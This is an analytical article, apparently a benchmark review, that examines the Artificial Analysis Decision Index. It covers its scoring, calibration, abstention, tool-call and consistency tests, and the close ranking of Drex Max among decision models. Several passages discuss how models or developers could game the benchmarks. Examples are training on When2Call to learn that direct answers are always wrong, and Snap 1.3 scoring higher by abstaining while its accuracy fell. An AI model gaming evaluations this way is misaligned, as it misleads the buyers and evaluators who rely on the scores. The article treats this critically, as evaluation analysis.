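Because the score gives credit for abstaining, a model can score higher even when its accuracy falls. On HLE-MultiChoice, the index's test of very hard questions, SubQ's Snap 1.3 scored higher than the previous version in December, although its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%. Artificial Analysis attributes the gain to abstention, as the new version attempted 22% of the questions and the old one 50%.

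### Clef and Celeris

Artificial Analysis gives a good example of two models with the same Decision Score and different strengths. On the document test, Clef answered all 15 questions correctly for 36% of documents, and Celeris-1.1 Decision did so for 24%. Clef's Brier score was 0.27 and Celeris's was 0.15. The results are

Clef: 50 × (1 + 0.36 − 0.27) = 54.5

Celeris: 50 × (1 + 0.24 − 0.15) = 54.5

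Clef gets 50% more documents right than Celeris, but loses the whole advantage through poor calibration. If Clef had reported its accuracy, 36%, as its confidence for every document, its Brier score would have been 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23. Its actual score was worse. The same calculation for Celeris gives 0.18, and its actual score of 0.15 is better, so its confidence does help to pick out the documents it got right.

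The two models are equally useful to someone who cares equally about every threshold. Hardly any company is in that position, since most will choose one threshold and keep it. The example below shows how much this can matter. The confidence levels are invented, but they reproduce the published accuracy and Brier score of both models. Out of 100 documents:

- Clef reports 70% on 45 documents, of which 18 are right, and 30% on 55 documents, of which another 18 are right.
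- Celeris reports 60% on 20 documents, of which 12 are right, and 15% on 80 documents, of which another 12 are right.

The table gives the total payoff for the 100 documents at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Clef | Celeris |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52 | 28 |
| 50% | −9 | 4 |
| 65% | −22.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the software acts on every document and the penalty for mistakes is small, so the more accurate model scores much higher. At 50%, the software acts on the 45 documents Clef is confident about, but Clef is wrong on most of them, and the company would have done better to give them all to a person. At 90%, neither model is confident enough for the software to act, so both are useless. Each model averages 9 across all thresholds, or 0.09 per document, which again gives 54.5.

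Clef's real confidence levels could be quite different, but Clef must still be ahead when the threshold is close to zero, because the software then acts on everything and Clef is more accurate. Since the averages are equal, Celeris must be ahead at some higher thresholds.

Calibration is also easier to fix than accuracy. A company could test Clef on a few hundred of its own documents, measure how often it is right at each level of confidence, and adjust the confidences to match. Even the crudest correction, replacing every confidence with 36%, would raise Clef's score to 56.5. For a buyer willing to do that work, Clef may be the better model despite its much higher price.

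### The objection to equal weights

The Decision Score weights every threshold equally, so half of the weight falls on thresholds below 50%, where the software would act on answers that are more likely wrong than right. Such thresholds are sensible when mistakes do little harm, for example when software suggests a label that staff can change with a click. A company that issues refunds would never set a threshold that low, so half of the score is irrelevant to it.

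Medical statisticians have made the same complaint about the Brier score. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) examines four common clinical scenarios and finds that the Brier score gives inappropriate results in each. One reason is that the score depends on how common a disease is, so the ranking of two tests can reverse when the mix of patients changes. Another is that it averages over thresholds that no doctor would consider.

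Artificial Analysis could have weighted the thresholds unequally and still rewarded honesty. Gneiting and Raftery present Mark Schervish's theorem that practically every proper scoring rule for yes/no outcomes is a weighted average over thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, while log loss gives much more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100% and so punishes confident mistakes more severely.

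Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose a compromise: averaging over only a plausible range of thresholds. They tried it on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors often recommend a preventive drug, tamoxifen, when a patient's risk exceeds a threshold, which guidelines put anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. One model, which they had tuned for a threshold of 2%, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, but it came first when they averaged over only the thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

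The same method would separate Clef from Celeris. Using the invented confidence levels above and only thresholds over 50%, Clef's average payoff is −7.2 per 100 documents and Celeris's is 0.4. A score for cautious users would put Celeris clearly ahead, while a score for users whose mistakes do little harm would favour Clef.

Even so, equal weights are a reasonable default for a public index, because Artificial Analysis can't know its readers' thresholds. The usual alternative, accuracy alone, is worse because for a yes/no prediction it amounts to using a single threshold of 50% and treating all mistakes as equally bad. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Fewer than 15% of the papers used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

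A company that knows its own costs can compare models on a sample of its own questions. If passing a question to a person costs $1 and a mistake costs $10, the company can run each model on the sample and apply the 90% threshold. It then adds $1 for every right answer the software acts on and subtracts $9 for every wrong one.

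## The tests on documents, workplace judgements and tool calls

Three of the six tests in the index resemble work that a company might give to software. AA-Paperclip (30% of the index) covers documents, EvalSafe-O*NET-AA (15%) covers workplace judgements, and When2Call (10%) covers when an AI model should use a software tool. Together they make up 55% of the index, and all three use the Decision Score. Of the three, Artificial Analysis discusses Drex Max's results only on AA-Paperclip.

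### AA-Paperclip

AA-Paperclip consists of 1,500 resumes, receipts, invoices, and research papers on AI and machine learning. Artificial Analysis keeps the documents private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. For each document, the model answers ten questions that ask for a fact from it and five that ask for a decision. For a hypothetical invoice, the facts might include the total and the due date, and a decision might be whether the purchase complies with a spending rule. A decision model can't write out a total, so it presumably has to pick the right one from a list, which is easier than finding it unaided.

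A document counts as correct only if all 15 answers are right. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all 15 right is 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%. Drex Max got 97% of individual answers right and passed 63% of documents, which fits this calculation well.

Conversely, the fifteenth root of an all-pass rate gives the single-answer accuracy that would produce it, as shown in the last column below.

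| Model | All-pass rate | Implied accuracy on single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Max) | 92% | 99.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna (Max) | 86% | 99.0% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 63% | 97.0% |
| GLiDE v1.2 | 62% | 96.9% |
| Decider v1.2 | 55% | 96.1% |
| Clef | 36% | 93.4% |
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | 24% | 90.9% |

The all-pass rate magnifies small differences in accuracy. Drex Max and Claude Haiku are only about two points apart on single answers, but Drex Max fails 37% of documents and Claude Haiku fails 8%. A buyer who saw only the single-answer figures might reasonably choose the cheaper model, without knowing that Drex Max would produce more than four times as many faulty documents. Snap 1.3, which led the revised index in December, passed 69% of documents, according to Artificial Analysis. That implies an accuracy of about 97.6% on single answers, so even the newer model is much closer to Drex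 Max than to Claude Haiku.

With 15 answers per document, a model with 97% accuracy can have an all-pass rate anywhere from 55% to 97%, depending on how its mistakes are distributed. Its 3% error rate produces an average of 0.45 mistakes per document. It would fail 45% of documents if every mistake fell in a different one, but only 3% if the mistakes came 15 to a document. Drex Max's all-pass rate of 63% is near the bottom of the range because its mistakes are spread out. Dividing 0.45 by the 37% of documents it fails gives about 1.2 mistakes per failed document, so most of them have just one wrong answer.

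### Decisions and extractions

Drex Max made all five decisions correctly on 71% of documents and all ten extractions correctly on 88%. Because each document has twice as many extractions as decisions, these percentages understate the difference between the two skills. The fifth root of 0.71 is 0.934 and the tenth root of 0.88 is 0.987, so Drex Max gets roughly 6.6% of decisions and 1.3% of extractions wrong, a fivefold difference.

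Of the 1,500 documents, about 435 have a wrong decision and 180 have a wrong extraction. Since 555 documents fail overall, about 60 must have both. If Nace.AI eliminated every wrong extraction, the all-pass rate would rise to 71%, while eliminating every wrong decision would raise it to 88%.

Other decision models also get documents wrong mostly because of the decisions. This matters to Nace.AI's customers because an audit involves finding the figures and then judging whether they comply with a rule, and Drex Max is considerably less reliable at judging compliance.

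### Confidence in a whole document

Artificial Analysis multiplies the 15 answer probabilities to get one confidence per document, so a model that is 97% confident in every answer is only 63% confident in the document.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose two answers depend on the same line of an invoice, so the model has an 80% chance of getting both right and otherwise gets both wrong. It correctly gives each answer an 80% probability. The product is 64%, which is too low, and the model can't output the fact that the two answers are correlated. For Drex Max, the assumption seems to hold fairly well between the two kinds of question, since 0.71 × 0.88 = 0.62, very close to its actual all-pass rate. It could still fail for particular groups of questions.

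Multiplying also magnifies overconfidence. If a model is right on 97% of single answers but reports 99% confidence in each, its expected loss on a single question is only 0.02 points of Decision Score. Over a document with 15 answers, its confidence is 0.99¹⁵ = 86%, but it gets only 63% of documents entirely right. Its expected Decision Score is 67.2, compared with 69.8 if it had reported 63%. At a weight of 30%, this 2.6-point loss lowers the overall index by 0.8 points, about as much as separates the top three decision models. A developer who wants to rise in the ranking might therefore benefit from working on very small errors in high confidences, even though correcting them would make little difference to a customer who asks one question at a time.

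### When an all-or-nothing standard fits

All-or-nothing scoring suits work in which software acts on a whole document and nobody checks it afterwards. Reading the date on an invoice correctly doesn't help if the program then pays the wrong supplier. Legal work can be similar. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes a test of AI agents, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a piece of legal work gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

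The standard is too harsh for a recruiter who wants a searchable database of resumes. If the software gets one candidate's graduation year wrong, the other 14 answers are still useful. It is also too harsh for companies that can have a person check single answers. Among 1,000 documents like those in the test, Drex Max would get about 450 of the 15,000 answers wrong, in 370 documents. If its confidence were well calibrated for each answer, staff could check a few doubtful answers per document instead of rereading 370 documents in full.

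The choice of 15 questions also affects the result. At 97% accuracy on each answer, a model would pass 86% of documents with five questions and 40% with thirty, so all-pass rates from different tests are hard to compare. AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, gives AI models projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of its tasks. Drex Max's 63% on the document test doesn't show that it is the more capable model.

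A company can adjust the figure to its own work. If it needs only three facts from each invoice, each about as hard as those in AA-Paperclip, it should expect Drex Max to get all three right for about 96% of invoices. If it needs three decisions per invoice instead, Drex Max would get all three right for about 81%.

### EvalSafe-O*NET-AA

O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes what people in each job do and the skills and knowledge they need. Dorsey, writing for the OECD, says it covers nearly 1,000 occupations. Benchmark developers can use it as a ready-made list of work, including jobs they might not have thought of.

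TypeSafe AI, the company behind Jev, used O*NET to build a benchmark of judgements about workplace documents. EvalSafe-O*NET-AA is Artificial Analysis' implementation of it. The model reads the material, chooses from the permitted answers and gets a Decision Score for each question. A mistake on one question doesn't affect the scores for the others.

The right answer to such a question can be hard to determine. In an example from outside the benchmark, *The Thirty-Cent Judge*, the developer paddo (2026) describes using Jev for a product that compares a retailer's prices with those of its competitors. The existing software had left 9,081 pairs of listings unresolved, and nobody had time to check them. For each pair, Jev estimated the probability that both listings were for the same product and picked the main difference from six options, such as pack size or a different product in the same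 range. The job took 13 minutes and cost $0.32. The software recorded a match at a probability of 80% or more and a mismatch at 20% or less. The remaining 30% of pairs stayed in the queue for a person to check.

Paddo read 50 of the verdicts and judged 48 acceptable, but warned that this reading was "not ground truth". For one pair in the queue, a human reviewer had already accepted a roll of material as a match for a listing of twice the width. Jev put the probability of a match at 6%, and paddo agreed with Jev. A benchmark that treated the reviewer's decision as correct would have penalised Jev heavily for what was probably the right answer.

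The source of the answer key is a particular concern because TypeSafe sells a decision model that competes in the index. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), presents Jev as a match for existing language models on quick, structured decisions. A company naturally builds tests around the tasks it designed its product for, so the product may do well on them even if the company doesn't intend to cheat. According to paddo, TypeSafe's launch tests on workflows measured agreement with the average of two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, rather than correctness. Paddo doesn't mention the O*NET benchmark, which may work differently. If its answer key also came from those two models, the benchmark would probably favour language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and decision models trained to imitate them.

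The main safeguard is that Artificial Analysis runs all the evaluations itself, so TypeSafe can't choose the settings that suit Jev or publish only the good results. The questions themselves could still be biased. If a bias gave Jev ten extra points on this test, its index score would rise by 1.5 points, more than the gap between first and third place.

There is little sign that this distorted the result for Drex Max. Jev was not among the top three decision models, and any advantage for Jev would have made it harder for Drex Max to come first. The test also provides an outside check on TypeSafe's claim that Jev is calibrated, which Almeida describes as meaning that "higher confidence means higher accuracy". This is weaker than calibration as defined earlier. A model that is right 60% of the time at 80% confidence and 70% of the time at 95% confidence would fit Almeida's description but be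 badly overconfident, which the Decision Score penalises.

### When2Call

Language models can use outside software, such as a weather service or a company database, through tool calls. The developer gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and the information it requires. The model writes a request in a format that software can read, and the software runs it and returns the result. A model can make a mistake before it writes the request, by deciding to call a tool when it should have done something else.

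Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, turned that choice into a multiple-choice test. They did the work at the chip company NVIDIA. The model sees a request, the available tools, if any, and four possible responses. In one of their examples, the model has access only to a database of student records and the user asks for grades. The four options might look like this, with wording invented here:

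| Kind of response | Example | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "She got an A in history." | No |
| Tool call | Look up the student's record | No |
| Follow-up question | "Which term do you mean?" | No |
| Unable to answer | "I can't look up grades with this tool." | Yes |

This database doesn't contain grades, but a model might still call the tool because records and grades sound similar. Answering directly is wrong on every question in the test because Ross and colleagues included only requests that need a tool, such as those that require live information. A model that answers directly must be making something up.

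They started from questions written by people for an existing benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, filtered out those that a knowledgeable model could answer without tools. It then helped to produce up to three versions of each remaining question. The first left the question unchanged, so the correct response was to call the tool. In the second, Mixtral removed information that the tool required, such as the date for a weather tool, so the model being tested should ask for it. In the third, Mixtral wrote a related request that the tool couldn't fulfil.

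The test set has 3,652 questions. The model should call a tool for 1,295 of them, ask a follow-up question for 1,062 and admit that it can't answer for 1,295. A model that always called a tool would be right 35% of the time.

Most language models of the time did only somewhat better. Ross and colleagues tested eight openly available models, which scored between 43% and 51% on their main accuracy measure. Larger models were not reliably better. On questions that came with no tools, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 still chose the tool call 57% of the time. These models are now old, so their results help explain why the test seemed necessary in 2025 but are weak evidence about current models.

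Ross and colleagues compared the probabilities that each language model assigned to the four responses. They didn't ask the models to name an option, because the order of the options can affect the answer. This format suits decision models, which produce such probabilities anyway. In a real product, a decision model could also choose the next step and leave a language model to write the tool call or the question to the user.

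However, a developer can train specifically for When2Call. Ross and colleagues released a training set built the same way as the test. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on it, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 70%. Some of this improvement was real, because the model's accuracy also rose from 36% to 78% on BFCL questions for which no tool was suitable. But a model could also learn that the direct answer is always wrong, which would raise its success rate when guessing from 25% to about 33% without teaching it anything useful. Artificial Analysis redesigned the index partly to prevent gaming, so it makes sense that When2Call's weight fell from 25% in version 1 to 10% in version 2.

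When2Call also doesn't test a common decision, which is whether a tool is necessary at all. A model that looks up the capital of France wastes time and money, but it would lose no points on When2Call, where every request needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) introduces a later test of this decision, When2Tool. Its 2,700 test tasks range from easy ones that a model can mostly solve without tools to hard ones that it almost never can. The easy tasks show whether a model calls tools too often, and the hard ones show whether it recognises its own limits. The easy tasks may be more informative for a company that pays for every tool call.

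## The tests on declining to answer and on consistency

When2Call gives a model credit for responding that it can't help. Two more tests in the index include an "I don't know" option on every question: AA-Omniscience-Decision v1.1, which covers factual knowledge, and HLE-MultiChoice v1.1, which covers hard academic problems. The last test, AA-Symmetry, checks whether a model gives the same answer when a question takes a different form. Each of the three counts for 15% of the index, and a model's tendency to decline affects its score on all of them.

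### Facts and exam questions

AA-Omniscience-Decision is adapted from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, medicine and finance. In the original test, Artificial Analysis asks language models 3,000 questions, which they answer in their own words. A decision model needs a list of options, which makes the task easier because the model may recognise a name it couldn't have produced unaided.

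HLE-MultiChoice uses text-only, multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. In version 1 of the index, the test had no option to decline, so models had to guess on questions they couldn't answer.

Unlike the facts test, the exam is public, so a developer could train a model on its questions. Artificial Analysis says that private datasets make up 45% of version 2, which is the combined weight of AA-Paperclip and AA-Omniscience-Decision. Both tests with an "I don't know" option had a weight of 25% in version 1.

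Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broader ranking of language models, counts accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the avoidance of made-up answers separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. The Decision Score combines the two in one number, so it can rise because a model knows more or because it guesses less.

### Ten ways to say "I don't know"

The option to decline appears in ten different wordings. Artificial Analysis gives no specific reason in its announcement, but one of its general aims for version 2 was to prevent gaming. If the wording were fixed, a developer could train a model to favour the exact phrase "I don't know" whenever a question looks hard. The model would score well and then fail for a customer whose list says "Unclear" or "Not enough information". With ten wordings, the model has to respond to the meaning of the option.

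A decision model scores the text of each option, and some phrases may score higher for reasons unrelated to the question. Varying the phrase across ten wordings should also partly cancel out these effects.

The protection is limited because a developer can write paraphrases too. It also doesn't protect against a model that has learned to decline anything resembling an exam question, whatever the wording.

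### What declining is worth

In the Decision Score, *p* is the model's confidence in its answer, and Artificial Analysis notes that any probability on "I don't know" lowers *p*. A model that puts 80% on its top answer scores 98 if that answer is right and 18 if it is wrong. If it moves 30 points of that probability to "I don't know", leaving 50% on the top answer, the scores become 87.5 and 37.5. If it puts everything on "I don't know", both *p* and *c* are zero and the score is 50.

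Declining is therefore a safe middle course. If the true chance of being right is *q*, answering changes the expected score by 50 × (2*pq* − *p*²) compared with declining, so answering is better when *q* is more than half of *p*. At a stated confidence of 50%, a model gains by answering only if it is right more than 25% of the time, and at 90% it has to be right more than 45% of the time.

A model whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right therefore never gains by declining. If it has a 20% chance of being right and reports 20%, it scores 52 on average, two points more than it would get for "I don't know". On these tests, declining raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise overstate its confidence.

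By this standard, decision models do very badly on HLE-MultiChoice. According to Le Fil IA's *Baseten lance Bison-1 et Groundhog-1* (2026), Base Labs' Bison 31B had the highest score on the test, 51, among the 19 models on version 2.1 of the index in late November. A model that declined every question would score 50, and one that picked at random from five options and reported 20% confidence would score 52. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles and nobody reads them before publication, so the figure may be wrong, but the article's AA-Symmetry score for Bison, 89, matches the one Artificial Analysis published. Drex Max was probably among the 19 models, in which case it scored 51 or less.

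HLE-MultiChoice therefore mostly measures how well a model avoids overconfidence. A model that gave every answer with full confidence and got 10% right would score 10, while a model that always declined would score 50. That 40-point gap is worth six points on the overall index, even though the lower-scoring model solved more problems.

Knowledge can make more of a difference on the facts test. Le Fil IA gives Bison a score of 60, which put it eleventh. A model could get that score by answering a fifth of the questions with certainty, all correctly, and declining the rest, or by answering every question with 45% confidence and being right 45% of the time. Bison's very different places on the two tests suggest that caution helps much less when other models know the answers.

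### How Snap 1.3 gained by answering less

Subquadratic's Snap 1.3 is the clearest case of abstention raising a score. In Artificial Analysis's HLE-MultiChoice results, it attempted 22% of the questions and had an accuracy of 2%, while Snap 1.2 attempted 50% and had an accuracy of 9%.

Out of 100 questions, Snap 1.2 would decline 50, get 9 right and get 41 wrong. If it had 50% confidence in every answer it attempted, its average score would be

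(50 × 50 + 9 × 87.5 + 41 × 37.5) ÷ 100 = 48.25

It would have done better to decline all 100, because it was right on only 18% of its attempts and, at 50% confidence, needed to be right on 25% to break even.

Snap 1.3 would decline 78 questions, get 2 right and get 20 wrong. At 50% confidence, its average would also be 48.25, so there would be no gain. As the table shows, whether the newer version scores higher depends on how confident the two models were. The table assumes that each model was equally confident in every answer it attempted.

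| Confidence in attempted answers | Snap 1.2 | Snap 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (18% and 9%) | 50.8 | 50.1 |
| 50% | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| 80% | 41.2 | 44.6 |
| 100% | 34.0 | 41.0 |

If each model's confidence had matched its accuracy, Snap 1.2 would have scored slightly higher because it could answer more questions correctly. The newer version scores higher only if both models were more than 50% confident in answers that were nearly always wrong. The actual confidence levels surely varied from question to question, and Subquadratic may have changed them between versions, but overconfidence is the most likely explanation for the gain.

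Rewarding this change is reasonable because a wrong answer is usually worse than no answer when a person or a stronger model can take over, and Snap 1.3 gives about half as many wrong answers as Snap 1.2. In the earlier ticket example, a right answer saves $1 and a wrong one loses $9. At those rates, a company that acted on every attempted answer would lose $360 per 100 questions with Snap 1.2 and $178 with Snap 1.3, while a company that used neither for such questions would lose nothing.

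But on these figures, Snap 1.3 is no better than Snap 1.2 at declining the questions it would get wrong. If it were, the share of its attempts that are right should have gone up, but that share fell from 18% to about 9%. If Snap 1.2 had dropped 28 of its 50 attempts at random, it would have kept about 4 right answers and 18 wrong ones, compared with 2 right and 20 wrong for Snap 1.3. The numbers are small and chance may have played a part, but the new version seems simply to decline more often, and a user with nobody else to ask would be better off with the old one.

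Artificial Analysis publishes a non-hallucination rate alongside accuracy for both tests. If this rate is the share of questions a model declines among those it doesn't get right, it rose from about 55% for Snap 1.2 to 80% for Snap 1.3. A model that always declined would score 100% on this measure and zero on accuracy, so neither figure means much without the other.

The effect on Snap 1.3's overall index score was probably small. That score rose by about four points, and gains of 6 points on AA-Paperclip and 11 on AA-Symmetry account for roughly three and a half of them.

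### The same question in different forms

AA-Symmetry starts from 120 questions and adds variations that should not change the decision, 440 in total. Artificial Analysis describes three kinds of variation, which the examples below apply to the support ticket.

| Change | Original | Variation | Consistent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered options | Billing, Technical, Account | Account, Technical, Billing | Billing 80% both times |
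| Swapped labels | "Billing" | "Payments" | 80% for that team both times |
| Negated question | "Is this urgent?" | "Is this not urgent?" | Yes 97%, then No 97% |

"Swapped labels" could also mean exchanging the letters in front of the options, but Artificial Analysis describes the options in version 2.1 as "moved or reworded", which fits the example better. Only the negated question reverses the correct choice, so a model that tends to say yes regardless of the question would fail it.

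Consistency matters to companies because their software may take its list of teams from a database that returns them in no fixed order, or a manager may rename a team. Neither should change which team receives a customer's complaint. Bennett's comparison also measured sensitivity to the prompt, along with accuracy, speed and cost.

The order of the options can affect a decoder's result because its representation of each option can draw on earlier options but not later ones. Demir's BranchOne avoids this problem by scoring each option separately, so reordering the options can't change the result. This requires an extra run for every option, and a new label or a negation could still affect the result.

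### The Symmetry Score

AA-Symmetry doesn't use the Decision Score. For version 2.1, Artificial Analysis gives a question a score of 0 if the most probable option changes between its forms. If the choice stays the same, the score depends on how much the probability of that option moves. The formula first converts each probability *p* to a scale on which random guessing is 0 and certainty is 1. With *K* options, the converted value is

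(*p* − 1/*K*) ÷ (1 − 1/*K*)

The score is 1 minus the difference between the highest and lowest converted values.

Suppose the model always chooses the same answer to a four-option question, with a probability that ranges from 0.70 to 0.85. The lowest value is (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60 and the highest is (0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. The difference is 0.20, so the question scores 0.80. On a yes/no question, the same probabilities would give values of 0.40 and 0.70, a difference of 0.30, and a score of 0.70. The penalty is larger because the probability of the chosen answer on a yes/no question can only range from 50% to 100%, so a 15-point shift covers more of the range.

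A model scores 0 on every question where it doesn't keep its answer, so its average score over all questions can't exceed the share where it does. Artificial Analysis published that share for four models in version 2. The last column shows it as a number of questions.

| Model | Same answer in every form | Questions with a changed answer, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 99% | 1 |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 91% | 11 |
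| GLiDE v1.2 | 88% | 14 |
| Clef | 67% | 40 |

Clef changed its answer on a third of the questions after a change that shouldn't matter, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use it. Drex Max did much better, but 120 questions are too few to separate it from GLiDE. The margin of error on a rate of 91% is about five percentage points either way, and the two models differ by only three or four questions.

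Those few questions may have mattered for first place. Each is worth up to 0.125 points on the overall index, so four are worth up to half a point, and Drex Max led GLiDE by less than a point.

### Consistent refusals

Mammoth 27B scored 96 on AA-Symmetry in version 2, and Elephant 9B, also from Base Labs, scored 93. Artificial Analysis attributes these results to a high abstention rate. Both models often chose "I don't know" with high confidence in every form of a question, which counts as consistent.

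The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct. A model gets full marks for a question if it puts 98% on "I don't know" each time, or if it confidently repeats the same wrong answer. Declining also makes the test easier, because a model that answers has to say yes to one question and no to its negation, while a model that declines can say "I don't know" to both.

In the extreme case, a model that always declined with certainty would score 50 on each of the two knowledge tests. It would also score 100 on AA-Symmetry if every question there offered the option to decline. These scores would give it 30 of the 45 index points available on the three tests.

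In Mammoth's defence, a refusal that doesn't depend on the order of the options is more useful than an answer that does, because the company can plan for the questions it will have to pass on. But AA-Symmetry can't show whether a model could have answered the questions it declined. Artificial Analysis could score only the questions a model answers, but then a model could improve its score by answering only the easiest ones.

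Version 2.1 of the index uses a revised test, AA-Symmetry v1.1, which seems to have lowered Mammoth's score. Le Fil IA reports that Bison led the new test in November with 89, so Mammoth must have scored 89 or less, at least seven points below its earlier 96. The test makes up 15% of the index, so a seven-point drop would lower the overall score by about one point, and Mammoth's overall score did fall from 72 to 71. The revised test may give less of an advantage to models that decline to answer, although Base Labs could also have changed the model. Either way, scores from the two versions of the test aren't comparable.

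In December, Snap 1.3 took the lead on the revised test with 92, up from 81 for Snap 1.2. Artificial Analysis says the new version "increases consistency to 69% of questions, up from 53%". The 69% can't be the share of questions on which Snap 1.3 kept its answer, because the formula limits the score to that share, and a score of 92 requires at least 92%. It is probably the share on which neither the choice nor the confidence changed noticeably. If those questions scored close to 1, the remaining 31% would need to average about 0.74, which is plausible if the answer stayed the same but the confidence changed.

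The stricter count may be more relevant to a company with a fixed threshold. In the four-option example above, the model never changed its answer, and its score of 0.80 looks respectable. But with a threshold of 75%, the software would act on the answer at 85% and send the same question to a person at 70%.

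## What first place means

Drex Max had the highest score of any decision model on version 2 of the index, but its lead is too small to show that it is better than GLiDE v1.2 or Mammoth 27B. The ranking also leaves out language models, and a newer version of the index replaced version 2 within about a week.

### The margin and its uncertainty

Drex Max and GLiDE both have a published score of 73. Artificial Analysis rounds its published scores, so Drex Max's lead could be a few hundredths of a point or nearly a whole point. Mammoth's published score of 72 is also within a point of Drex Max's.

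A gap that small could easily be due to the choice of questions. Take the document test, where Drex Max passed 63% of 1,500 documents. The standard error shows how much such a result typically varies from one sample of similar documents to another. Here it is

√(0.63 × 0.37 ÷ 1,500) = 0.0125

or about 1.2 percentage points. With a fresh set of 1,500 documents, Drex Max would probably pass somewhere between 60.5% and 65.5%, and GLiDE's 62% is well inside that range.

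Both models processed the same documents, which allows a sharper comparison based only on the documents that one passed and the other failed. The rest don't help show which model is better. One percentage point is 15 documents. If the models are equally good, the typical size of a chance lead is about the square root of the number of disagreements. With 300 disagreements that is about 17 documents, so chance could easily produce a lead of 15. That lead would be significant at the usual 95% level only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 60 documents. They probably disagree on more, because each fails more than 550 and two models from different companies are unlikely to fail almost exactly the same ones. Artificial Analysis could settle this by counting the disagreements in its results for each document.

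AA-Symmetry is noisier because it has only 120 questions. The five-point margin of error on Drex Max's consistency rate contributes a standard error of roughly 0.4 points to the overall index. The document test contributes about 0.2, even though it has twice the weight. Combined, the two give a standard error of nearly half a point, and the other four tests increase it further. Drex Max's 73 could easily have been 72 or 74 with different questions of the same kind. The gap between two models varies less if they tend to fail the same questions, but a lead of under one point is still weak evidence that one model is better.

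Drex Max scored highest on the questions that Artificial Analysis asked, so the published ranking is correct. It is uncertain whether Drex Max would also score highest on other questions, which is what a buyer wants to know.

Artificial Analysis doesn't mention confidence intervals in its article on version 2, although it uses them elsewhere. Its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* specifies a 95% interval for every result when comparing companies that host the same model. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks AI agents on professional tasks, has a column for confidence intervals. Intervals on the Decision Index would probably have shown a tie for first place.

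The order may also depend on the weights. If all six tests counted equally, the document test would fall from 30% of the index to about 17%. That would help Mammoth, which passed at most 55% of documents but nearly matched Drex Max overall, so it must have done better on the other tests taken together. If both models were well calibrated and gave every document the same confidence, their Decision Scores on the document test would be 69.8 for Drex Max and at most 65.1 for Mammoth. If they also did equally well on When2Call, equal weights would put Mammoth ahead unless Drex Max's lead under the actual weights was more than about 0.7 points. That lead is between zero and one point, so either model could be ahead under equal weights.

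### GLiDE's lead on accuracy

Artificial Analysis also averages the six tests using measures that ignore confidence, and GLiDE leads Drex Max 60 to 58 on that average. Accuracy makes up half of the Decision Score, so a two-point lead in accuracy adds about one point on the index. Drex Max must have made up that point through better-calibrated confidence, greater consistency or both. If calibration accounted for all of it, Drex Max's average Brier score would have to be about 0.02 lower than GLiDE's.

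Which order is more useful depends on how the answers are used. If a company lets software label every incoming message, however uncertain the model is, it doesn't benefit from calibration, so accuracy is the measure to compare. If it sends doubtful cases to its staff, both measures matter. The accuracy figures also have sampling errors, so GLiDE's lead in accuracy isn't secure either.

Buyers can correct a model's confidence more easily than its accuracy, as with Clef above, so accuracy arguably deserves more weight than the index gives it. After such a correction, GLiDE might well score higher than Drex Max on the Decision Score too, though it would still cost several times as much as Drex Max for documents with many questions.

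### Language models on the same tests

Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 77 and GPT-6 Luna scored 76. Artificial Analysis describes these scores as about three points ahead of Drex Max. That gap is too large for the choice of questions to explain, unlike the gap between the top decision models. In a single list of all models, Drex Max would rank third at best.

The two language models ran at maximum effort, the setting at which they generate the most text before answering, but neither is its maker's strongest model. Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, the company's home page in early November, scores Claude Haiku 5.5 at 44 for finance and accounting and Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The larger models would probably also have scored higher on the Decision Index, at an even greater cost.

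The main argument for separate rankings is that the two kinds of model rarely compete for the same work. A company that has to sort 100 million messages a month, or needs each answer in a fraction of a second, can't use a model that takes 11 seconds and costs 15 times as much. A list headed by Claude Haiku wouldn't help that company choose a model.

On the other hand, a buyer has a task to complete and may not care how the model works. A firm that makes a few hundred decisions a day can afford any of these models, and a ranking without language models leaves out the best ones. The line between language models and decision models is also blurred. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna through its Decisions API, and Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) compares the calibration of that version with that of four decision models, two of them made by Liquid AI. It reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy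 of 7.2 points for Luna and 0.8 for Liquid AI's best model.

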